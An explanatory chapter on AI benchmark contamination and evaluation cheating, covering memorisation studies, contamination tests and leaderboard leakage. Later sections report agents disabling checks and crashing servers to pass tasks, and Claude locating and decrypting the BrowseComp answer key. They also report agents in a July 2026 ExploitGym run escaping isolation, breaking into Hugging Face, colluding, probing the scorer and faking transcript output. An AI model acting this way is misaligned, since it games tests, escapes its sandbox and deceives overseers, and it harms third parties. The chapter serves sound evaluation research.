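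Whether memorisation makes a famous proof invalid as a test item depends on the construct being measured. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many prime numbers by multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding one, which gives a number whose prime factors are not on the list. Reciting this proof is good evidence of mathematical knowledge but no evidence of an ability to find proofs. A tester might instead ask for a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Euclid's argument works after a small but real change (multiply the listed primes by 4 and subtract one), but that proof is in textbooks too. Mathematicians also build on proofs they remember, so the ability to find proofs includes remembering techniques, but not remembering the solution to the exact problem on the test.

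Coding exercises are the hardest of these cases. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, includes a function that flattens a nested list. For every MBPP problem, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent exercise in Olmo 3's training data. But working programmers have also seen such exercises, and they use them again in their work. When the researchers trained the model on variants of half of MBPP, its accuracy rose from 46% to 54% on the other half, and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, so the training seems to have taught it some programming. A high MBPP score can therefore support the claim that a model writes routine functions, but not the claim that it solves unfamiliar problems, because none of the problems are unfamiliar.

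### How testers look for contamination

Which of the four kinds of storage a tester can find depends on the design.

| Design | Exact wording | Item beneath the wording | Answer string | Family pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the items | Yes, after several copies | No | No | No |
| Reworded questions | Yes | No | Only if the options change too | No |
| New questions of the same kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
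| Different benchmark for the same ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mixed with other differences |

Testers can search public training data directly. Developers usually look for long strings of text that the data share with a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues instead looked for shared meaning. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into lists of numbers that are similar when passages have similar content, took the passages closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. No single published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches. The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for one of the last stages of Olmo's training. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

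Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to work from a model's behaviour. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. A benchmark's public file lists its questions in some arbitrary order, and a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer it. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

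1. The tester asks how probable the model finds the whole file in its published order.
2. The tester shuffles the questions, say 99 times, and asks again each time.
3. If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the chance of that happening without contamination is 1 in 100.

Oren and colleagues improve on this by cutting the file into 50 blocks, comparing the published order with the average shuffle in each block, and testing whether the difference is reliably above zero. They tried the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had contaminated themselves, and it found every benchmark that appeared ten or more times in the training data. It became dependable at about four copies and could not detect a benchmark that appeared only once.

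A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but doesn't show that this raised its score. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it can't detect reworded questions. When Oren and colleagues applied it to four public models in 2023, they found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports far more with the same test, in models of about 7 billion parameters on multilingual benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph, and if the file keeps these together, even a model that never trained on it may assign the published order a higher probability. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the base version of Gemma passed the test.

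A tester who can see only a model's answers can reword the questions and check whether the score falls, but a fall may only mean that the new versions are harder, as with audit items. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) summarises work by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a rise instead. They had copies of a model delete parts of 100 questions, reword them and add irrelevant text, and then had the same model answer from the combined results. Many models did better than with one faithful copy of each question, and Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments triggered memories of the benchmark. The evidence is indirect, because several versions of a question also give a model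 several chances to interpret it.

Dekoninck and colleagues correct for difficulty with reference models. Their method, ConStat, takes 20 well-known models and a second benchmark, and works out which score on the original benchmark normally goes with each score on the second. If S is the model's score on the original, R its score on the second benchmark and H(R) the score on the original that normally goes with R, then

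estimated inflation = S − H(R)

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. Reference models with that score would be expected to score 37% on the original benchmark, but this model scores 72%, so its score is inflated by an estimated 35 points. The second benchmark can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different test of the same ability. Comparing the results from all three shows how far the inflated performance carries over.

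The method also detects inflation that no search of the training data would reveal, such as when a developer chooses the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark. But it measures inflation only relative to other models. If training has raised every model's score by ten points, the method estimates zero inflation for each.

### GSM1k and the models of 2024

The most direct check is to write a new version of the benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write new problems like those in GSM8K, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed the checks and became GSM1k. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07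 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. Memorisation seems to be only part of the reason. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was modest. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions leaked through the model used to grade Math-Shepherd's reasoning during training.

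Even models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, either because their developers had filtered the training data better or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large did equally well on the old and new problems while the smaller Mistral models did not, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

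### CleanScore

In September 2026, Opoku and Banahene released the most careful test so far of how rewording questions affects models' scores. They had a language model rewrite each public question in two new forms with the same numbers, facts and answer. The *public-form advantage* is a tested model's score on the public form minus its average score on the two new forms, averaged over all questions. For example, a model that answers the public form and only one of the new forms correctly has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on that question.

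To allow for changes in difficulty caused by rewording, they also had 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions written from scratch and kept private. Each has one form in the style of the public benchmark and two rewordings. Since no model can have been trained on them, any gap in scores between the forms must come from the rewording or chance. An auditor subtracts this gap from the public-form advantage and allows two further points of error in either direction, in case rewording affects the private questions differently from the public ones.

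The subtraction makes the result much less precise. Suppose the public-form advantage is between −2 and +5 points, and the gap on the private questions is between −4 and +6. The part due to exposure could then be anywhere from −2 − 6 − 2 = −10 points to 5 + 4 + 2 = +11 points.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The ten estimates ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and every interval included zero. The original limit on response length cut off many answers, up to 41% for one model. A rerun with a longer limit raised one model's GSM8K score from 71% to 93% but did not change the conclusion.

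Their rule for declaring contamination requires both the raw advantage and the corrected one to be clearly above zero. It almost never flags a clean model, but it would miss most contaminated ones. In simulations with a true advantage of ten points, the raw interval alone detected the advantage in at least 96% of audits, while the full rule did so in only 5% on GSM8K and 11% on ARC.

### The planted leak

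To find out what such an audit overlooks, Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated four models from different families, each with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions mixed with 900 other records, and held out another 100 questions for comparison. They repeated this four times per model. Because the training also changed the models' general ability, they measured how much more scores improved on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones. In the first run, for example, one model's score rose by about 15 points on the leaked questions and fell by nine on the held-out ones, giving an effect of 24 points.

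| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| **Average** | **25.2** | **19.2** | **6.0** |

On average, 19.2 of the 25.2 points gained, or 76%, carried over to paraphrases that the models had never seen. An audit comparing the original with a paraphrase would detect only the remaining six points. The 95% interval for the share it would miss is wide, from 50% to 113%. At 100% or more, the audit would show no gap or a gap in the wrong direction, as happened with StableLM. In one run, OLMo's accuracy on the other questions fell by 34 points, so much of its large gain was protection from forgetting.

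An audit can miss contamination on ARC for a simpler reason. The fresh forms reword the question but keep the original answer options, so a model can recognise the correct option by its text. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on 100 questions, each followed by the text of its correct option. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the reworded ones, so an audit would have reported an advantage of −2 points for the leaked questions. When the researchers reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained. In an earlier attempt, the training records ended with the letter of the correct option instead of its text. Accuracy fell by 18 points because the scorer compared only the texts of the options, so memorising the letters could not help.

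These results weaken earlier reassuring findings based on rewording, including the CleanScore audit's own null results. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, that audit put the visible advantage at no more than about five points. If 76% of the effect is hidden, the total inflation could be about 22 points. If half is hidden, it could be about 11, and if all of it is hidden, the audit sets no upper limit. This objection does not apply to GSM1k, because its problems are new and have their own answers.

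The experiment doesn't show how large the hidden share is in ordinary training. Leaked questions made up a tenth of the training records, which is a high concentration, and the experiment used only small models and two benchmarks, one of them with a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues found instead that the whole gain vanished when the questions were reworded. Their models were even smaller and could solve almost no competition problems they hadn't seen in training, so they may not have been capable enough to recognise a reworded problem. If so, the hidden share could be even larger in more capable models, but neither experiment tested any.

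### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI published it in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 existing problems and kept 500. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers had already repaired in a public Python project. The model is given a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it isn't shown. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

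One reason was faulty items. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentions, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description leaves out. Since OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%.

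The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the correct repairs and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints, and people then reviewed those cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised.

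Faulty items lower scores and contamination raises them, but here contamination let a model pass a faulty item. One test required a parameter called *edit_only*, which the problem description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 included it because it recalled that the project had added the parameter in a later version. An equally skilled model without that memory would have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, though OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

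Knowing a project's history is often part of a programmer's skill, but *edit_only* came from a version that did not yet exist when the fault was open. Nobody who fixes a new fault can remember the repair, so knowledge of the repair is construct-irrelevant for the claim that people wanted the benchmark to support. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model had reproduced a complete repair.

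### Does contamination matter less for strong models?

Some developers and researchers reply that contamination hardly affects large modern models. Part of the reason is that high scores leave little room to improve. A model that would solve 95% of a test without having seen it can gain at most five points from contamination, while one that would solve 40% can gain up to 60. This is probably why GSM1k made little difference to the scores of the leading models of 2024. But the possible gain is small only on tests that are easy for the model, and developers mostly compare their best models on hard ones.

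A better argument is that models forget questions they saw earlier in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into training data and measured how much better models did on those questions than on others. The amount of training text usually recommended is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. With that amount, four copies of each question raised a 774-million-parameter model's score by almost 16 points. With 15 times that amount, 12 copies had no measurable effect on a smaller model. Four copies raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train on more than ten times the recommended amount.

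*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds forgetting, but 144 copies still had a detectable effect at the end of training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies. *The Contamination Paradox* offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that how much a model memorises depends on its size and on the share of its training text that comes from the benchmark. Adding fresh text shrinks that share, and a larger model can store more.

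Models also need a lot of further training to forget test items, so they have no time to forget items that appear in the last stages of training, as the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo's data did. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of an amount of contamination that they consider realistic. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples that included four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR problems. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining MuSR problems than versions trained without the copies. The estimate is rough because the amount of contamination came from a coding benchmark, MuSR has no natural copies in Olmo's data, and for one model part of the difference came from the uncontaminated version getting worse.

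The evidence therefore supports the reply well for questions that a strong model would solve anyway, and for scattered copies early in a long training run. The reply is doubtful for difficult benchmarks whose questions or near-copies appear in the final stages of training. OpenAI's audit shows that leading models can still recite some items. No one knows how many points this adds to their scores, because the largest model in any of these planted-leak experiments had 9 billion parameters.

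## Answers that reach the model during the test

A model with a web browser can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if they never appeared in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. An agent built to research questions online was reasoning about a medical question when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the question and its answer. The agent abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer on the page.

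*Test-time leakage* means that answers or scoring details reach the model during a test. A memorised answer is already in the model when the test begins, so cutting off the internet would not remove it. Later versions of a project's code can give a model the same answer either way. GPT-5.2 passed one SWE-bench Verified problem because it recalled a parameter from a later version of the project. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found models looking up later versions of the code during the test.

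Leakage also differs from proper tool use. An agent that looks up a drug's side effects in a reference work is doing what a doctor would do. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask whether the source would still help if the question had been written that morning. The reference work would still help, but the Chegg page would not exist yet. Some sources fall in between, such as a published case report that an examiner turned into a question. The report exists independently of the test, but a doctor with a new patient has no such report to find.

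### Comparison with an exam hall

Exam boards hire proctors to stop candidates from looking up answers. A tester of AI agents can see more than a proctor, because the *transcript* of a run records the agent's searches and commands, and often its written reasoning. But the tester can't always block internet access the way a proctor bans phones, because the agent may need the internet for the task itself.

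Boards also retire questions after a time to limit *item exposure*, the number of people who have seen a question and could pass it on. The maker of a public benchmark cannot recall copies that other people have posted. Testing can also leave new traces online. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) that some shopping sites turn search queries into lasting public pages, so one agent's searches may leave clues for the next.

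If somebody steals an exam paper, the exam board has to write a new one, because candidates who have read the old one cannot forget it. Someone testing an AI model can remove the leak and run the model on the same test again, with no memory of its first attempt. But stolen answers can spread faster among AI agents than among people, because thousands of copies of a model may take the test at once, and a copy that finds the answers may be able to pass them to the rest.

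### Which inference fails

Suppose an agent answers 180 of 200 medical questions correctly but finds published answers to 50 of them by searching the web. Kane's scoring premise holds because the agent did give 180 correct answers, but generalisation fails because it would probably have done worse on 200 new questions. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample of questions and does not account for this expected drop.

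A solution left in the test environment undermines extrapolation. CAISI's *Background* describes how agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched a project's stored history for information about later changes. If every problem came with such a history, an agent could do equally well on 500 more of them, so its score would generalise to similar problems. But the score would be weak evidence of how well the agent could fix a new fault, because the project's history would not yet contain the repair.

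If an agent can access the scoring code, a passing score may not show that it solved the task. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything. An agent that can only read the tests can still write code that gives the right output only for the values they check.

### How often CAISI found cheating

Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old transcripts for such cases. They define *evaluation cheating* as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule, even if it had no way to determine what the tester intended.

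Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model gets hold of the solution during the test, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Grader gaming does not always involve a leak, since an agent can do this by crashing a server without knowing how the scorer works.

| Benchmark | What models did | Minimum share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
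|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the stated weakness | 4.8% |

The shares below 1% are too small to affect most conclusions, but 4.8% could matter a lot. If a model properly solved 20% of the tasks and cheated on another 4.8%, almost a fifth of its apparent successes would be false.

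Cheating can also distort comparisons between models. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Leaks may therefore exaggerate the lead of the strongest models, and they disadvantage any model that keeps to the intended task.

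### How much web search inflates scores

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on medical questions from six benchmarks, including 149 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. They used a language model to judge whether the pages the agent retrieved gave away the answer.

| Benchmark | Score without search | Score with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
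|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, although the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Most of that gain presumably came from useful medical information. On MedMCQA, search raised the score by 15 points, and the agent found leaked answers to 24.3% of the questions. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% of those where its searches led to benchmark-related sites but to neither the question nor the answer. If the leaked answers account for that whole difference, they added about 3 of the 15 points (0.243 × 13.1).

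Wang and colleagues say that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure comes from HLE, and seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search turned up a benchmark-related site (20.8%). The evidence is weak, because the agent found only three leaked answers, worth at most 2 points, and the standard error of a score on 77 questions is almost 5 points. The same subtraction for MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, gives an inflation of −3 points. The agent probably searches more on hard questions, and so finds more benchmark-related sites.

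The leak rate also depends on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, compared with under 3% for Tongyi. When people checked the judge's results on Medbullets, they found that it had caught about five in six leaks.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, were the first to study the problem formally, in 2025. They looked for cases where models visited Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. According to CAISI, blocking the site lowered models' performance by about 15%. How much this matters depends on which questions the figure covers. If 3% of a benchmark's questions had leaked and accuracy fell by 15 points only on those, the total score would fall by less than half a point.

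### Claude and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp uses 1,266 problems to test whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Its makers encrypted the answers so that an ordinary search would not reveal them, but people have since repeated some in papers and online discussions. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's report, reports that Claude found answers in such sources for nine problems.

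On two more questions, after long searches had failed, Claude guessed from the question's odd specificity that it was taking a test. It then worked through the benchmarks it knew until it identified BrowseComp, and found the benchmark's published code, which included the password for the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that Claude then wrote its own program and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Anthropic, as quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), knew of no earlier documented case in which a model suspected it was being tested without knowing which test it was, then identified the test and found its answers.

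This case involved both memory and leakage, since Claude knew the benchmark's name from training but had to find the answers during the test. Encrypting answers to keep them out of search results therefore gives little protection if the password is public and the test-taker can program.

Claude found unintended solutions to 0.24% of the problems when one agent worked alone and 0.87% when several worked together. The teams processed much more text, which gave them more chances to find a leak. Scores may therefore rise partly because of leakage when a tester allows more effort.

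### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. A successful attack yields a *flag*, a piece of text that serves as proof. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the best agent solved 157 tasks under a two-hour limit. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running the benchmark on its own models, agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

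OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent much of their later work learning how the scorer operated and making false solutions look genuine. Among 100 agents that joined the attack around the same time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer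 for roughly 60% of them and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

OpenAI's first account, in July, described a search for solutions. METR's percentages are uncertain, because an AI model classified the motives and nobody checked its classifications in detail. Still, METR's explanation fits the facts better, since an agent that already has the flag gains little from stealing an answer key.

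The attack exposed credentials and some internal data at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Models that later take those tests might find the data with an ordinary search.

OpenAI reports that none of this improved the agents' scores. But its scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to fool, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags. Only their mistaken belief that the scorer included this check prevented a large rise in their scores. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others, which can only have lowered the success rate. Because the agents shared their discoveries, their results were no longer independent measurements of what one agent can do.

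The missing check also casts doubt on earlier successes. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the programs, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to attack through the intended weakness. If that estimate is right, the models must have obtained the flag in some other way for at least 70 of these tasks. The estimate may be too high, but OpenAI's scorer could not distinguish flags obtained in other ways from those obtained through the intended weakness.

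### When finding the answer counts as success

Testers often want models to be resourceful. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug and installs the new version has done the job well. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden shortcuts can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

A reasonable rule is to count a found answer as a success if the same method would be available and acceptable in the domain the claim covers. Installing the later version of a program is a success if the claim is that a model can keep a company's software up to date, but not if the claim is that it can repair newly discovered faults.

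BrowseComp is a harder case because it is meant to measure skill at finding obscure information on the web, and its encrypted answer key was itself on the web and hard to find. But when somebody asks an agent to trace a half-remembered article, there is no encrypted file that names the article. Claude's two solutions are good evidence of persistence and programming skill, but they don't show that it could have found the original sources.

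The attack on Hugging Face meets only half of the rule. The route was available, so the attack is strong evidence of what a criminal could do with such a model. Epoch AI argues that the attack should not have been a surprise, because several independent benchmarks had already indicated this level of ability. But no customer would accept a break-in as a way of finishing a job. A tester can report both facts, but the ExploitGym score should count neither, because OpenAI ran the benchmark to learn whether a model could exploit the given weakness itself.

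Testers can settle many such cases in advance by stating which methods they will accept. On CVE-Bench, CAISI originally forbade models to look up any additional information about the weakness, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code. Under the new rules in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, models may inspect the source code but may not look up published attacks, and causing the required damage by any other means counts as a failure.

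### What the remedies cost

Isolation prevents leaks but can make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. Agents had mostly used the internet to install software, so an offline coding test may lose little if the tester installs the usual packages first. Taking a research agent offline, however, would remove the ability the tester wants to measure. The tester can instead block sites known to hold answers, but will probably miss some copies. Isolation can also fail, as OpenAI's agents showed.

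Testers need to publish whatever level of access they choose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not, and it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

Transcript review doesn't change the agent's working conditions, so it doesn't make the test less realistic, but it takes a lot of work. At CAISI, several AI models flag suspicious transcripts and people check the results. The flagging became more reliable once the models also received the intended solutions. Review also depends on accurate transcripts. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in at least 96 of the transcripts from the July incident. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but its AI reviewers had missed others, and better fakes would be harder to detect.

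After finding a leak, the tester has to decide how to score the task. When a team of Claude agents took BrowseComp, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and Claude still solved eight of them, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have given 85.94%, which is too harsh on a model that could solve most of them properly. Leaving them out would have given 86.69%, but that score would cover a slightly different set of problems. A rerun is the fairest option, although blocking sites makes the test slightly less like using the real web. The choice hardly matters here because the standard error of the score is about one percentage point.

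Deliberately impossible tasks give testers a check that doesn't depend on transcripts, since any pass must be false. But they can provoke the behaviour they are meant to detect. In the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. A tester who includes impossible tasks should therefore let the agent report that a task cannot be done, and give it credit for saying so.

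## What to publish and what to keep private

Isolating an agent during a test does not help if its developer downloaded the questions beforehand. Many evaluators therefore keep their tests private, but some parts of a test are more useful when published. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, distinguishes three things an evaluator can disclose: the construct, the distribution and the set.

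An evaluator can disclose a test's construct, distribution and set separately. The construct is the ability being tested, such as giving good medical advice. The distribution is the process that produces items for it, including the blueprint, the sources and the writers' habits. The set is the list of items in one exam. One construct can have many distributions. For example, the school problems in GSM8K and the extremely hard ones in FrontierMath are both meant to measure mathematical ability. An evaluator can announce that it is testing medical advice without revealing that 70% of the questions ask for facts, or reveal that percentage without releasing any questions.

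### Evaluation as a game

Stanford AIMS Lab treats evaluation as a game in which the evaluator moves first, by announcing how it will choose and score items. The builder, meaning the developer, then decides how to train its model, and the evaluator publishes the score. Write f(θ) for the performance of model θ on task f, from 0 to 1, and μ(f) for how much that task matters in real use. The two sides then want different things:

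builder's reward = average of f(θ) over the tasks in the set

evaluator's goal = Σ μ(f) f(θ) over all tasks in the domain

Suppose the domain has 100 equally important tasks and a model succeeds at each half the time. The builder can do only one training run. A narrow run would raise the success rate to 100% on ten tasks the builder chooses, and a broad run would raise it to 60% on all 100.

| Training run | Score if the ten test items are public | Expected score if the ten items are secret | Performance over the domain |
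|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Broad | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the test items are public, the builder does best by choosing the narrow run, which is worse for everyone else, because a visible fixed set rewards only performance on its own items. A fixed set that stayed secret would favour the broad run just as a freshly drawn set would, so the problem comes from the items being visible.

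### Four premises

The argument for private items rests on four premises:

1. Developers train for what they can see.
2. What they can see is narrower than the domain.
3. If they cannot see it, they will train for the domain instead.
4. The loss of trust that secrecy causes is affordable.

An evaluator has to plan for developers who train for the tests they can see, because a score doesn't show which developers did so. Developers also have a reason not to, since their customers notice when a model is good only at tests. Public benchmarks have a good record too. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. But a benchmark can steer research in a useful direction and still exaggerate how far the research has got.

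The premise about narrowness holds for any fixed list of questions about a broad ability, but not when an evaluator can publish a program that generates unlimited items from the whole domain, such as multiplying six-digit numbers.

The third premise is the weakest. A developer who cannot see the items trains for the items it expects. Stanford AIMS Lab proves a limit on the resulting loss for a test that scores one secretly drawn task:

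loss ≤ 4B × TV

The loss is how far the builder's model falls short of the best possible one over the domain. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that must be moved to turn the weights the builder expects into the true weights. If the two sets of weights match, the loss is zero.

For most realistic errors, though, the limit is too loose to be useful. Suppose the four parts of medical advice each deserve 25%, and a developer expects 40% of the test to be on facts and 20% on each of the other parts. TV is then 0.15. With B equal to 1, the theorem allows a loss of up to 60 percentage points, and once TV reaches 0.25 it rules out nothing. The theorem supports the idea that secrecy pushes effort in the right direction, but only if developers expect a broad test, which is a reason to publish a clear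 statement of the construct.

Secrecy can also backfire. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reviews theoretical models of people adapting to a hidden scoring rule. In some models, the evaluator makes worse decisions because it does not know what the people it is judging believe about the rule. In others, groups that pool their results work out the rule, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Some secrecy is still better in most of the models.

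Whether the loss of trust is affordable depends on who runs the test and what else they disclose.

### How a secret set leaks through its scores

Suppose an evaluator keeps 100 items secret and reports only total scores. A developer submits 100 versions of a model, each with a long-run success rate of 50% on such items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, and the best of 100 independent scores is usually about 2.5 standard errors above the average. The best version therefore scores about 62%, but would score about 50% on a new test. The developer gets this 12-point excess without seeing any questions. The real excess would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, but it would not disappear.

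This may already have happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest, according to Truong and colleagues. If all 27 had been equally good and their results independent, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high.

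An entrant who can see the questions but not the answers can do more damage. Many machine learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle, give entrants this access. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, an entrant could submit 100 random answer sheets and keep those that score above 50%. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance. Answering each question with the majority answer among the kept sheets would therefore score about 70%, even though the entrant has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

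### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, reduce this leak by publishing a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. The evaluator chooses a step size η and then does the following:

1. It scores each new submission on the secret items.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than η, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it.
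3. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

For example, suppose η is 5 points and the published best is 50%. Submissions that score 47%, 53% and 55% all get the same reply, "50%". One that scores 57% gets "55%", and a later submission must then score above 60% to change the published best. An entrant who submits random answer sheets can no longer tell which of them did slightly better than chance.

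If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, an ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows about tenfold, while Blum and Hardt's limit on the Ladder's error grows by about a quarter. They also used real entries to a Kaggle competition to test a version that sets its own step size. Its ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, however, so the trial is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it was needed.

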